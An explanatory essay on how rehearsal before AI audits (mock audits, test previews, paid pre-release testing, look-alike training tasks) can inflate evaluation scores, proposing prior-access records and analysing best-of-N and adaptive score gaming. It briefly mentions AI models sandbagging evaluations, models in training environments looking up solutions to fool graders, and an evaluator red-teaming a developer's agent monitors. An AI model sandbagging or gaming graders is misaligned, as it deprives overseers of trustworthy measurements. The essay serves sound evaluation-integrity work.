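# Rehearsal before AI audits: how mock audits and test previews weaken evaluation results, and what can be done

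## What rehearsal before an audit is, and how it can change what a result means

Rehearsal before an AI audit is practice that a developer gets before the official test or audit of its system. A consultant may play the auditor for a few days, a reviewer may hand over a list of things to fix, or the people who run a test may let the developer see some of its questions early. The term *rehearsal service* covers any such practice run, preview or coaching, paid or free. Other fields have long used rehearsal, as when pupils sit mock exams or firms hire consultants before a certification visit. It matters in AI because people outside the developer increasingly act on test results that they cannot check. The developer may use practice to repair a fault, or to get a model through one particular test while its behaviour elsewhere hardly changes, and the improved result can look the same either way.

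### Evaluations, audits and the people who rely on them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark might consist of several hundred harmful requests, such as for help with a poison or a phishing campaign, scored by how often the model complies. The paper defines an audit more broadly, as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also interview staff, read incident logs and ask who signed off a risk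 assessment.

Developers also test their own systems, with better access than any outsider has. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledges this but judges self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because an organisation may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. Lawmakers have started to act on such worries. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews.

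Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need reliable results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits on what these people can see for themselves. Consumers treat scores as a stand-in for qualities they cannot assess. Funders direct money to high scorers. Regulators cannot directly observe what a system can do, and work from public scores, audits, incident reports and press coverage.

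People who rely on a test result use it to predict how the model will behave outside the test. An insurer, for example, wants to know how often a model will help someone do harm over the next year, across millions of conversations, but the test covers only a few hundred conversations that an evaluator wrote. Generalizing from the few hundred to the millions is uncertain even under good conditions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The generalization relies on the assumption that the model responds to the test prompts much as it responds to other prompts of the same kind. Once a developer has seen the prompts and worked on them, that assumption needs its own evidence.

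### What each kind of rehearsal passes on

A *readiness assessment* is a review that lists the gaps a developer should close before the real audit. The reviewer compares the developer's records and procedures with published requirements. The developer learns where it falls short, but learns little about the coming audit that it could not have read in those requirements.

A *mock audit* is a full practice audit that uses the criteria of the real one but gives no official result. The developer learns about its own gaps and also how an auditor works, including which questions auditors ask, what evidence they accept and how severely they judge a lapse. The consultancy Elevate markets mock audits for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. Elevate's *Mock Audit Results* describes a service in which a consultant or internal team acts as the certification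 auditor, asks the same questions and demands the same evidence. A report then sorts the findings into conformities, observations, minor nonconformities and major nonconformities. A major nonconformity would block certification. Elevate advises holding the mock audit six to eight weeks before the first stage of the real audit and repeating it after the fixes.

An *evaluation preview* gives a developer access to the content of a test before the official run. This content can be the test's items, its grader, its scores, or close equivalents of any of these. Access to scores alone counts, because a developer who submits several versions of a model and sees how each one scores learns which version suits the test without reading any of the questions.

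Sellers do not use these labels consistently. Elevate itself suggests treating a mock audit as an optional readiness assessment. Someone judging a result will therefore learn more by asking what information was exchanged than by asking what the contract called the exercise.

Even without test items, a mock audit can lead to good or bad preparation. Suppose the consultant finds that nobody signed the company's risk assessments. The company can start having a competent person review them, or it can collect the missing signatures the week before the auditor arrives. Either response would produce the better audit success rates that Elevate advertises for its clients.

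### Validity, and the three parts of a score

*Evaluation validity* is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it about behaviour outside the test. This definition follows an argument-based account in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), on which validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines measurement validity more simply, as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure, but that wording makes validity sound like a fixed quality of the test. The argument-based account suits rehearsal better because rehearsal can undermine the conclusion drawn from a score without changing any item or grading rule.

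*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly without adequately covering what it is supposed to measure. Many AI benchmarks have weaknesses even before anyone rehearses for them. In a review by Bean and colleagues, summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a little under half of the benchmarks had no reported justification or evidence that they measured their intended concept. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

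For a test that a developer has had the chance to rehearse, it helps to write the score as a sum:

observed score = property + test-specific gain + noise

The property is the score the model would get on all the cases the test samples from, such as the share of harmful requests of a certain kind that it refuses. The test-specific gain is any extra score the model gets on these particular items. Noise comes from chance in which items the evaluator picked, randomness in the model's answers, and grading errors.

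In a simulation of the market for AI evaluation, Dave and colleagues draw each measured score from a bell curve centred on the model's true capabilities, weighted by what the benchmark rewards. The curve narrows as the number of test items grows. A score drawn this way reflects only the property being measured and noise. For a model that truly fails 10% of the time, a 500-prompt test will usually land within about 2.6 percentage points of the truth, and a 2,000-prompt test within about 1.3. Adding prompts does not shrink test-specific gain in the same way. If the developer has seen and patched all 2,000 prompts, the longer test gives a more precise estimate, but of the wrong failure rate.

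The middle term can also be negative. On tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is the convenient result. Brundage and colleagues list sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to stay below a safety threshold, among the things that undermine an evaluation, along with overfitting to known test sets.

### Two ways to fix fifty failures

Suppose a model complies with 50 of the 500 harmful requests in a safety test, a failure rate of 10%. Nobody has tuned it to the test, so we can assume it also fails on 10% of fresh requests of the same kind. A preview then shows the developer the 50 requests the model complied with.

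In case A, the developer reads the 50 failures and notices, for example, that most of them came from requests framed as fiction. The developer trains the model on a large and varied set of new fictional framings. Failures fall to 3% on both the test and fresh prompts. In case B, the developer trains the model to refuse the prompts on the list, or adds a filter that catches them. Failures fall to 1% on the test but only to 9% on fresh prompts.

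| | Before the preview | Case A: general fix | Case B: patched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the official 500 prompts | 50 (10%) | 15 (3%) | 5 (1%) |
| Failure rate on fresh prompts | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| Improvement on the official test | | 7 points | 9 points |
| Part that carries over to fresh prompts | | 7 points | 1 point |
| Part that does not | | 0 points | 8 points |

Case B has the better official result, and a regulator with a pass mark of 2% would pass it and fail case A. Yet out of every million harmful requests of this kind, the model in case A would comply with about 30,000 and the model in case B with about 90,000. It is true that the model in case B refuses 99% of these 500 prompts, but most readers would take this to mean that it refuses about 99% of such requests, when it refuses only about 91%.

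Case A is *remediation*, a change that removes a fault both on the test and off it. Case B is *test-specific tuning*, a change that raises the test score more than it improves the property. The eight points that do not carry over are *score inflation*. These definitions depend on effects, not intentions. Real changes often combine the two, and even case B includes one point of real improvement, though a single set of 500 fresh prompts is too small to distinguish 9% from 10%.

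The example is simplified in that it counts only harmful requests. A developer could get case A's numbers by making the model refuse far more requests of all kinds. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that a model can raise its aggregate safety score by refusing indiscriminately, which makes it less useful on harmless requests. Such a model would also refuse new harmful prompts, so the change would look like remediation. Only a test that includes harmless requests would reveal the loss of usefulness.

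The two cases differ in the column of fresh prompts, which exist only if someone has kept them back. A *held-out set* consists of test items that the evaluator keeps from the developer until the official run, and preferably afterwards too. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, answers or near copies in a model's training data. It can happen without any rehearsal, when a developer collects training text from the internet and the test is in it. This is a problem for public benchmarks such as the programming test SWE-bench Verified. A preview can also inflate a score without contamination, for example through a filter that sits outside the model and involves no training data. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on evaluation inputs and outputs unless the auditor explicitly agrees, which would cover both contamination and previews that inflate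 scores without it.

Held-out items can show whether a model does worse on prompts its developer never saw, but not whether the evaluator was testing for the right thing. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, switching from public benchmarks to private held-out ones narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer their model as a source of hypotheses, so this result is a reason for caution about held-out tests but doesn't establish how often they fall short.

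### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s come up whenever people discuss this problem, usually as if they were one. They cover different parts of it.

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, in a paper reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. It holds that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income. The relationships then broke down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. In an encyclopedia entry on *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart later called the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The entry also quotes the anthropologist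 Marilyn Strathern's better-known restatement of 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Others have extended the law further, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that go by its name.

The original wording closely fits the case of the 500 prompts. Before the preview, a model's record on those prompts was a fair guide to its record on others. In case B, the developer optimized for those prompts directly, so the model's record on them was no longer a fair guide to how it would do on others.

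Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in the mid-1970s that the more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Applied to AI, Campbell's law predicts that demand for rehearsal will grow as laws, contracts and investors put more weight on a result. It also predicts that safety staff will spend their time on whatever the test happens to cover, and that scores won't show this harm to their work.

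One of Campbell's examples is close to an evaluation preview. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, for fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test, but most people still considered it a scandal. Campbell added that people were still debating whether tutoring on similar items from other tests was acceptable. The same question applies to AI developers who buy training tasks that resemble an evaluation.

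### Four links, each of which can fail

The sale of a mock audit or a preview does not by itself make the later result worthless. For a rehearsed result to mislead, four things have to happen:

1. The rehearsal service passes on information about the official test.
2. The developer tunes the system to that information.
3. The score rises by more than the property does.
4. The reader of the result cannot tell.

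A rehearsal may not give the developer any inside information about the audit. A consultant who works only from the published clauses of a standard tells the developer nothing it could not look up. Elevate's sales material shows that companies can buy practice for an AI audit, but it is not evidence that anyone is leaking test items to them.

Developers may put what they learn to good use. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers addressed before release. A rule against telling developers anything would have prevented those fixes. But developers can also tune a model to a preview without acting in bad faith. An engineer with 50 failing prompts and a release date in three weeks will probably start by fixing the model's responses to those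 prompts. Choosing between two versions of a model by their preview scores is also a form of tuning.

Whether the score then rises more than the property does depends on the test and the fix. Work on the previewed items sometimes teaches the model something that carries over to other cases, and on a large and varied test the easiest way to score well may be to have the property. Volkswagen's diesel cars are at the other extreme. Their software recognised the laboratory emissions test and kept pollution within the limits there, but the cars exceeded those limits on the road.

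The last link currently looks the strongest. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outside assessors access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers in authority may also have reasons not to look hard. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target want to show that it has been met, and may hold back when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the outcome. Still, this link can be easy to break. A reader who knows that the developer saw the 50 failing prompts beforehand has reason to ask for a result on new ones before believing the 1%.

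## Recording what the developer saw before the test

A *prior-access record* is a written list of what a developer saw of a test before the official run, when they saw it, in what detail and how often. Readers need one because they cannot get this information from the score.

Each record covers one official result, and each entry describes one occasion on which the developer received information about that test. The developer should write the entry at the time, because six months later people may not remember whether a consultant's slides showed real questions or invented ones. The evaluator should keep a separate list of everything it sent out, and the two sides should compare lists before the official run. The developer's list will usually be longer, since the evaluator cannot see what the developer bought elsewhere. The developer should also record free help, and anything it learned while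 testing an earlier model if the evaluator still uses the same items.

### Practice audits for management standards

An auditor certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001 reads documents and interviews staff. Elevate counts 38 controls in the standard and says a company submits 75 to 100 items of evidence. Its mock audit covers leadership and AI policy, risk and impact assessments, data and model development, staff training, communication with users, and monitoring. Elevate advises clients to follow the graded findings with a plan that gives every fix a named owner and a deadline.

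The client also rehearses the interview. Elevate tells companies to practise presenting documents and walking through their processes "until your team operates smoothly". According to its page, auditors find procedures that exist only on paper when they try an escalation path and nobody answers, or when they ask how staff check the AI's outputs and hear about intentions instead of evidence. A team that has twice practised the escalation question will answer it well even if nobody has ever escalated anything. The entry should therefore name the staff the consultant coached and list the questions they practised, so that the real auditor can interview somebody else or ask for the log of an actual incident.

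A readiness assessment needs a shorter entry that gives the date, the reviewer and the list of gaps. In the record for a test of a model's behaviour, both services will normally have a row of "none". The row is still useful because, without it, a reader who hears that a company "rehearsed its audit" can't tell whether the rehearsal involved test prompts.

### Paid testing before release

Arena runs a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reports that developers had also used it for more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025, when Arena had no products for sale.

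In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, launched a paid service named AI Evaluations. According to LMArena's *New Product*, the service is offered to businesses, AI laboratories and developers, who get an analysis of how their model fared with the site's users, representative samples of the feedback behind the analysis, and a committed delivery date. LMArena says the service is meant to help buyers understand their models' strengths and weaknesses and ultimately improve them. Its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the customers that use the results for this purpose.

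The Next Web reports that annualised revenue from the service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Arena's chief executive told TechCrunch that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models after the main training run. That suggests customers see the service at least partly as an input to development. According to the research firm Sacra, they pay by the volume of battles, votes and prompts. The invoices therefore show roughly how much testing a developer did, which is useful to anyone checking a prior-access record.

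LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method, released or not, with no preferential treatment. Equal treatment prevents favouritism, but it doesn't stop developers from rehearsing. There may be little to memorise, since the site's users write their own prompts. However, a developer that buys an evaluation learns what those users like, and the same community decides the public ranking. Tuning a model to the community's tastes is ordinary product improvement if the model's eventual customers share them. But if the community happens to favour long answers or a cheerful tone, the ranking will rise by more than the model improves.

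The entry for a service like this should give the number of versions tested, the number of votes, and whether the developer read samples of the feedback. It should also state whether the developer used the results to choose which version to release, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a rival of Arena, reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mainly from contracts with frontier laboratories, which buy private evaluations, user preference data and launch-day benchmarking. A laboratory could get its practice, some of its training data and its launch-day result from one supplier, so the entry should list each of these on its own line.

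### Training tasks and simulated workplaces

Developers also buy material that a model practises on directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. A *task* here is an instruction plus a grader. The *environment* is the setting where the model works, such as a copy of Airbnb's website, a spreadsheet program or a folder of code containing a bug.

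In a study for the research group Epoch AI, published in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer laboratories and the startups that build these environments. Several said that a task costs $200 to $2,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One interviewee said that a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At $200 to $2,000 a task, 500 tasks in the style of a 500-task benchmark would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which a large developer can easily afford.

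An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarking ones by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's guess based on one firm's orders, but it fits the other interviews, in which training was the main use. Laboratories buy most of these environments to train models for tasks their customers want done, such as filing expense reports, rather than to rehearse for a particular test.

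*RL Environments are Worthless*, by Chakra Labs, which sells such tasks, compares the trade to preparation for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The benchmark is the real exam, the environment is a book of practice papers, and the graders are the answer key. The company argues that a student who practises for the SAT also learns algebra, which is useful outside the exam. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but there is good reason to think it is often right. If a model practises on thousands of different spreadsheets, remembering the answer to one won't help it with the next, so the training mostly rewards whatever works on spreadsheets in general.

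This depends on having varied tasks and a grader that the model can't fool. Barber and Denain's interviewees cared most about the grader, and described models that looked up a solution or found the fix in a later version of the code. It also depends on how well the skill transfers. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much. Chakra Labs wants tasks to resemble what users will eventually do, but some sellers make them resemble a benchmark instead. Barber and Denain note that the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Practice on those can still teach real skill, but it also teaches the benchmark's format and how its grader tends to score answers.

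A prior-access record should list task sets that share a source, format or grader with the official test, including sets the developer built in-house. It can't list every task in a training run and doesn't need to. The developer has to supply this information, because sellers often don't know how their product is used. One founder, asked whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples of good work, said that it would be "pretty hard to answer". The entry should also show whether the deal was exclusive. A comparison between two rivals may still be roughly fair if both trained on the same look-alike tasks, but an exclusive set can raise only one rival's score.

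### Findings that evaluators return before release

Government institutes and independent evaluators test models before release and tell the developer what they found. The people involved usually wouldn't call this rehearsal, and it has clear benefits. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the US and UK institutes with concrete improvements in its systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026, when a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One bug left the agents' calls to helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it. The fix presumably covers all such calls, not just those made during a test, so this was remediation. Still, a later assessor who only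 repeated METR's attacks would find less than one who invented new ones.

Developers often go through more than one round of testing. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and then the launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). If OpenAI received findings between the rounds, the earlier round gave it a preview of the later one, at least for assessors who reused their test items.

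Running a test can reveal it to the developer even when the evaluator reports nothing. Evaluators commonly access an unreleased model through the developer's own servers, which receive every prompt. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) offers assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning the company doesn't keep the prompts and replies. A record should state whether such an arrangement was in force.

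Sometimes the developer supplies the test items itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The institute's experts found a single method of attack that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's familiarity with the requests doesn't weaken that finding, since the safeguards failed on requests the company had picked. If the safeguards had held, that familiarity would have been a reason for doubt, because prior access makes results that suit the developer less credible.

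The public terms barely cover what developers may do with what they learn. On 5 May 2026 the US institute, CAISI, which had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing before and after release, support information-sharing and encourage "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not specify whether a company may train on test prompts or findings.

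OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The excerpts require the assessor to keep its own work product confidential and get written approval before publishing. They contain no matching limit on OpenAI's use of the findings. The full contracts may well have one, but readers of the excerpts can't assume so.

*Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, sets out the strictest public terms of this kind. SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations and shares neither solutions nor scoring information for its private tasks. It reports only summary figures, so that developers can't work on particular items. It also keeps a held-out set that it shows to nobody, and plants canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. Canada's innovation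 department, ISED, is more open to detailed feedback. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* accepts that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make a model safer. Both policies are defensible, but they leave the developer knowing very different amounts about the test, and the phrase "tested before release by an independent evaluator" doesn't distinguish between them.

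### Filling in the record

Ten fields cover all of these exchanges.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The rules or pass mark the developer saw, and whether they were already public |
| Format | What it learned about the form of the test: question types, tools, time limits, evidence requested |
| Sample items | Examples or look-alikes, how many, and who wrote them |
| Live items | Items from the official test that it saw, supplied or could have logged |
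| Answers | Solutions, model answers or expected verdicts |
| Grader | The marking guide, grading software or judge model, or repeated use of any of these |
| Scores | Totals, scores by category or results for single items |
| Number of runs | Every version and every attempt for which a result came back |
| Dates | When access began and ended, and when the developer last changed the model |
| Who paid | The payer, any exclusivity, and any rights that came with the money |

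The record should say who paid for the test, because funders can get access to its contents. OpenAI, for example, funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and got to see most of its problems. The record should also say when the model was last changed. A preview can't influence a model that the developer has already frozen, although it can still influence a filter placed around the model.

"None" and "unknown" are different answers, and a blank is neither. A developer should write "none" only if somebody has checked.

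Suppose a developer, Tamarisk, needs an audit before an insurer will cover its chatbot. In October the auditor will inspect Tamarisk's records, interview its staff and test the chatbot with 500 harmful prompts. Tamarisk has had four exchanges relevant to the audit.

| Field | Mock audit | Paid test of candidate versions | Bought training tasks | Early run by the official auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
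| Criteria | Published standard | Same refusal policy as the official test | Same refusal policy | Full policy and pass mark |
| Format | Interview questions, list of evidence | Single prompts, as in the official test | Single prompts | Single prompts |
| Sample items | None | 20 | 3,000, written by the seller | None |
| Live items | None | None | Unknown: seller won't name its sources | 12 shown; all 500 crossed Tamarisk's servers with logging off |
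| Answers | None | None | Model refusals | None |
| Grader | None | Verdicts on the 20 samples | Grading instructions | Verdicts on the 12 |
| Scores | Findings report | One total per version | A score for every attempt | Total: 50 failures in 500 |
| Number of runs | 2 | 6 versions, once each | Many thousands of attempts | 1 |
| Dates | March and April | May | June and July | August; model last changed in September |
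| Who paid | Tamarisk | Tamarisk | Tamarisk, non-exclusive | Insurer |

In October the model fails on 15 of the same 500 prompts, so its failure rate has fallen from 10% to 3%. The insurer can use the record to judge how much of this improvement to believe. The mock audit doesn't matter here because it bears on the interviews and the paperwork. The auditor showed Tamarisk 12 of the 50 prompts that had failed. Fixing only those 12 would have lowered the failure rate by 2.4 points, to 7.6%. The other 4.6 points may reflect a general repair, but Tamarisk could also have been lucky in its choice among six versions, or the 3,000 training tasks may have included near copies of official prompts.

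The "unknown" cell is therefore the one to investigate. Tamarisk can give its 3,000 tasks to the auditor, who can search them for close matches to the 500 official prompts without revealing any more of the test. If the search finds 40 matches, the auditor should recalculate the failure rate without the matching prompts. If it finds none, near copies become a much less likely explanation, though the tasks may still have taught the model the style of the test.

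The auditor should also check the entry about logging by asking for the setting in writing and, if possible, for evidence of it from the server. If logging was on, Tamarisk's engineers could have read the whole test in August, and the limit of 2.4 points would not be valid.

### What the published report should disclose

Existing reporting templates cover much of the context a reader needs, but they are weak on what the developer saw before the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an AI evaluation. It asks evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. It also covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

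Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 under each heading, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what had been evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for process integrity, which covers how auditors were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on integrity. The sample mixes outside evaluators' reports with developers' own model papers, for which nobody hired an auditor, so the integrity score partly reflects documents written for another purpose. The reports also predate most current efforts to set standards.

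On an audit card, "access" means the auditor's access to the model. A prior-access record covers the developer's access to the test, and an evaluator could fill in both the access and integrity sections without mentioning it. A summary of the record fits most naturally under limitations, with the payments repeated under integrity.

AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, comes somewhat closer. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it complies. It discloses funding and other conflicts of interest, which versions of the model it could use and for how long, and any limits on access that affected its judgment. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. It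 has also promised to disclose which of its evaluations it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. From this, a reader can tell whether a developer could have seen a test, but not whether it did. SecureBio's ban on training and its held-out sets are its own additions to AEF-1, so a reader can't assume that other evaluators following the standard have them.

OpenAI's playbook calls for contamination checks and for the number of attempts the model had. That number counts tries at a task within the evaluation, so it wouldn't include a developer's tests of six earlier versions in May.

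Confidentiality terms could stop an evaluator from publishing even a good record. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the agreement's own terms confidential, so an assessor who wanted to reveal what OpenAI could see of the test might need OpenAI's permission. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, as Charnock and colleagues report. They recommend agreeing on narrow redaction rights before the work begins. That agreement should also cover the prior-access record, letting the evaluator publish the ten fields for every exchange and the developer ask it to withhold only the contents.

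Some contents should stay private anyway. The 12 prompts that Tamarisk saw are requests for help with serious harm, and printing them would also spoil them for later tests. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. On that model a regulator could inspect the prompts themselves, while the public report on Tamarisk would carry a statement like this one:

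> Before the official run, Tamarisk paid to have six versions of the model tested on similar prompts and used the scores to choose one. It trained the model on 3,000 similar tasks from a seller that did not disclose its sources. In August we ran all 500 official prompts on an earlier version, with logging off, and showed Tamarisk 12 of the 50 that failed. Tamarisk last changed the model in September. We used the same 500 prompts in October and have not tested the model on new ones.

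## Calculating how far repeated previews can lift a score

Readers can use the "number of runs" field in a prior-access record to estimate how far a score could have risen without any improvement in the model. If a developer tests several versions and reports the best result, luck will usually add a few points. The possible gain is much larger if the developer also uses each score to decide what to try next, although experiments suggest that developers who see only scores rarely achieve that gain.

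### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all equally good. Each would correctly answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind. On a 500-question test, a version's score will miss 70% by chance, with a standard error of

σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

A developer that picks one version in advance and tests it once is about as likely to be unlucky as lucky. One that tests all 27 and reports the highest score is reporting the largest of 27 errors. When N errors follow a bell curve, the largest of them averages at most

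σ√(2 ln N)

To see why, let M be the largest of the N errors and t be any positive number. Then e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all N errors X, and that sum averages N·e^(t²σ²/2). Since e^(t × average of M) is at most the average of e^(tM), it is also at most N·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives the formula.

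For 27 versions the limit is 5.3 points. If the errors are independent, the average gain is about 2.0σ, or 4.1 points, so the developer would typically report about 74% for a model whose true score is 70%. If the pass mark is 75%, a single run passes about 0.7% of the time, while the best of 27 passes about 18%.

| Versions tried | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation 0.75 | Chance that the best reaches 75%, independent errors |
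|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0.7% |
| 6 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | 4% |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points | 18% |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points | 52% |

Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated. Some of each version's luck is shared by all of them, such as an easy set of questions, and choosing the best version exploits only the luck that isn't shared. If ρ is the correlation between any two versions' errors, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). An evaluator can estimate ρ from the item-level results. Two independent versions that each score 70% would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the questions. If they match on about 90%, the correlation is about 0.75 and the excess halves. The chance that the best of 27 versions passes then falls from 18% to between 5% and 6%.

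A rerun on fresh questions removes the excess. The winning version scored highest partly through luck on the old questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones. If the developer names one version beforehand and gets only one run, that version's expected score returns to 70% and its chance of passing to 0.7%.

For the same reason, luck in a rehearsal doesn't carry over to an official test with different questions. In May, Tamarisk used another supplier's prompts to choose among its six versions. Chance errors on those prompts could not have improved its October result, though Tamarisk may have picked a version that really was better, or one that suited a grading quirk common to both tests.

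In practice, versions do differ in quality. Suppose their true scores also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the typical version is real, and the rest is luck. When the differences between versions are much larger than the noise, choosing the top scorer is mostly a sound way to find the best model.

### Letting each score guide the next version

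A developer that tries versions one after another can learn from the scores. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions and a model answers at random, so its true score is 50%. The developer submits 100 sets of random answers and receives only the total score for each. About half of the sets score below 50%. The developer reverses every answer in those sets, which puts nearly all 100 slightly above 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote among the resulting sets.

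Each set now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance. Majority voting adds up these slight agreements, so the combined answers score about 64%, without the developer needing to see the answer to any question. The best of the 100 original sets would have scored only about 56%. With 500 submissions, the majority vote reaches about 79% and the best single set about 57%. On new questions the same procedure would still score 50%, because the model has learned nothing about the subject.

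In general, the error on a reused test of n items can grow like √(k/n) after k scores that each inform the next try. If the developer fixes all k versions in advance, it grows only like √(log k / n). The difference comes from how many models the evaluator has to allow for. For one version fixed in advance, the chance that its score misses the truth by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k such versions, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Keeping this overall chance down to δ requires a margin of

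ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

Doubling k barely changes this margin. With adaptive tries, however, the final model depends on the whole history of feedback, so the margin has to cover every model that some history could have produced. Even if the evaluator answers only "better" or "not better", k rounds have 2^k possible histories. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states a theorem that replaces k with the number of possible histories. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the margin grows roughly as √(k/n). For 500 items, 27 rounds and 95% confidence, the margin is 8.4 points for versions fixed in advance and 15 points for adaptive ones. Both are worst-case guarantees, so they are much larger than the average excess of 4.1 points.

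### Scoring rules that reveal less

An evaluator can slow this learning by giving less informative answers. The *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, relies on a second set of items that the developer may use freely. When the developer submits a model, the evaluator compares its scores on the open and hidden sets. If the scores are close, the evaluator returns the open score, from which the developer learns almost nothing new. If they are far apart, the evaluator returns the hidden score with random noise added, which keeps any single hidden item from affecting the answer much. The evaluator can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers before it needs new hidden items. A developer that doesn't overfit to the open set uses few of them, and can therefore submit a great many models.

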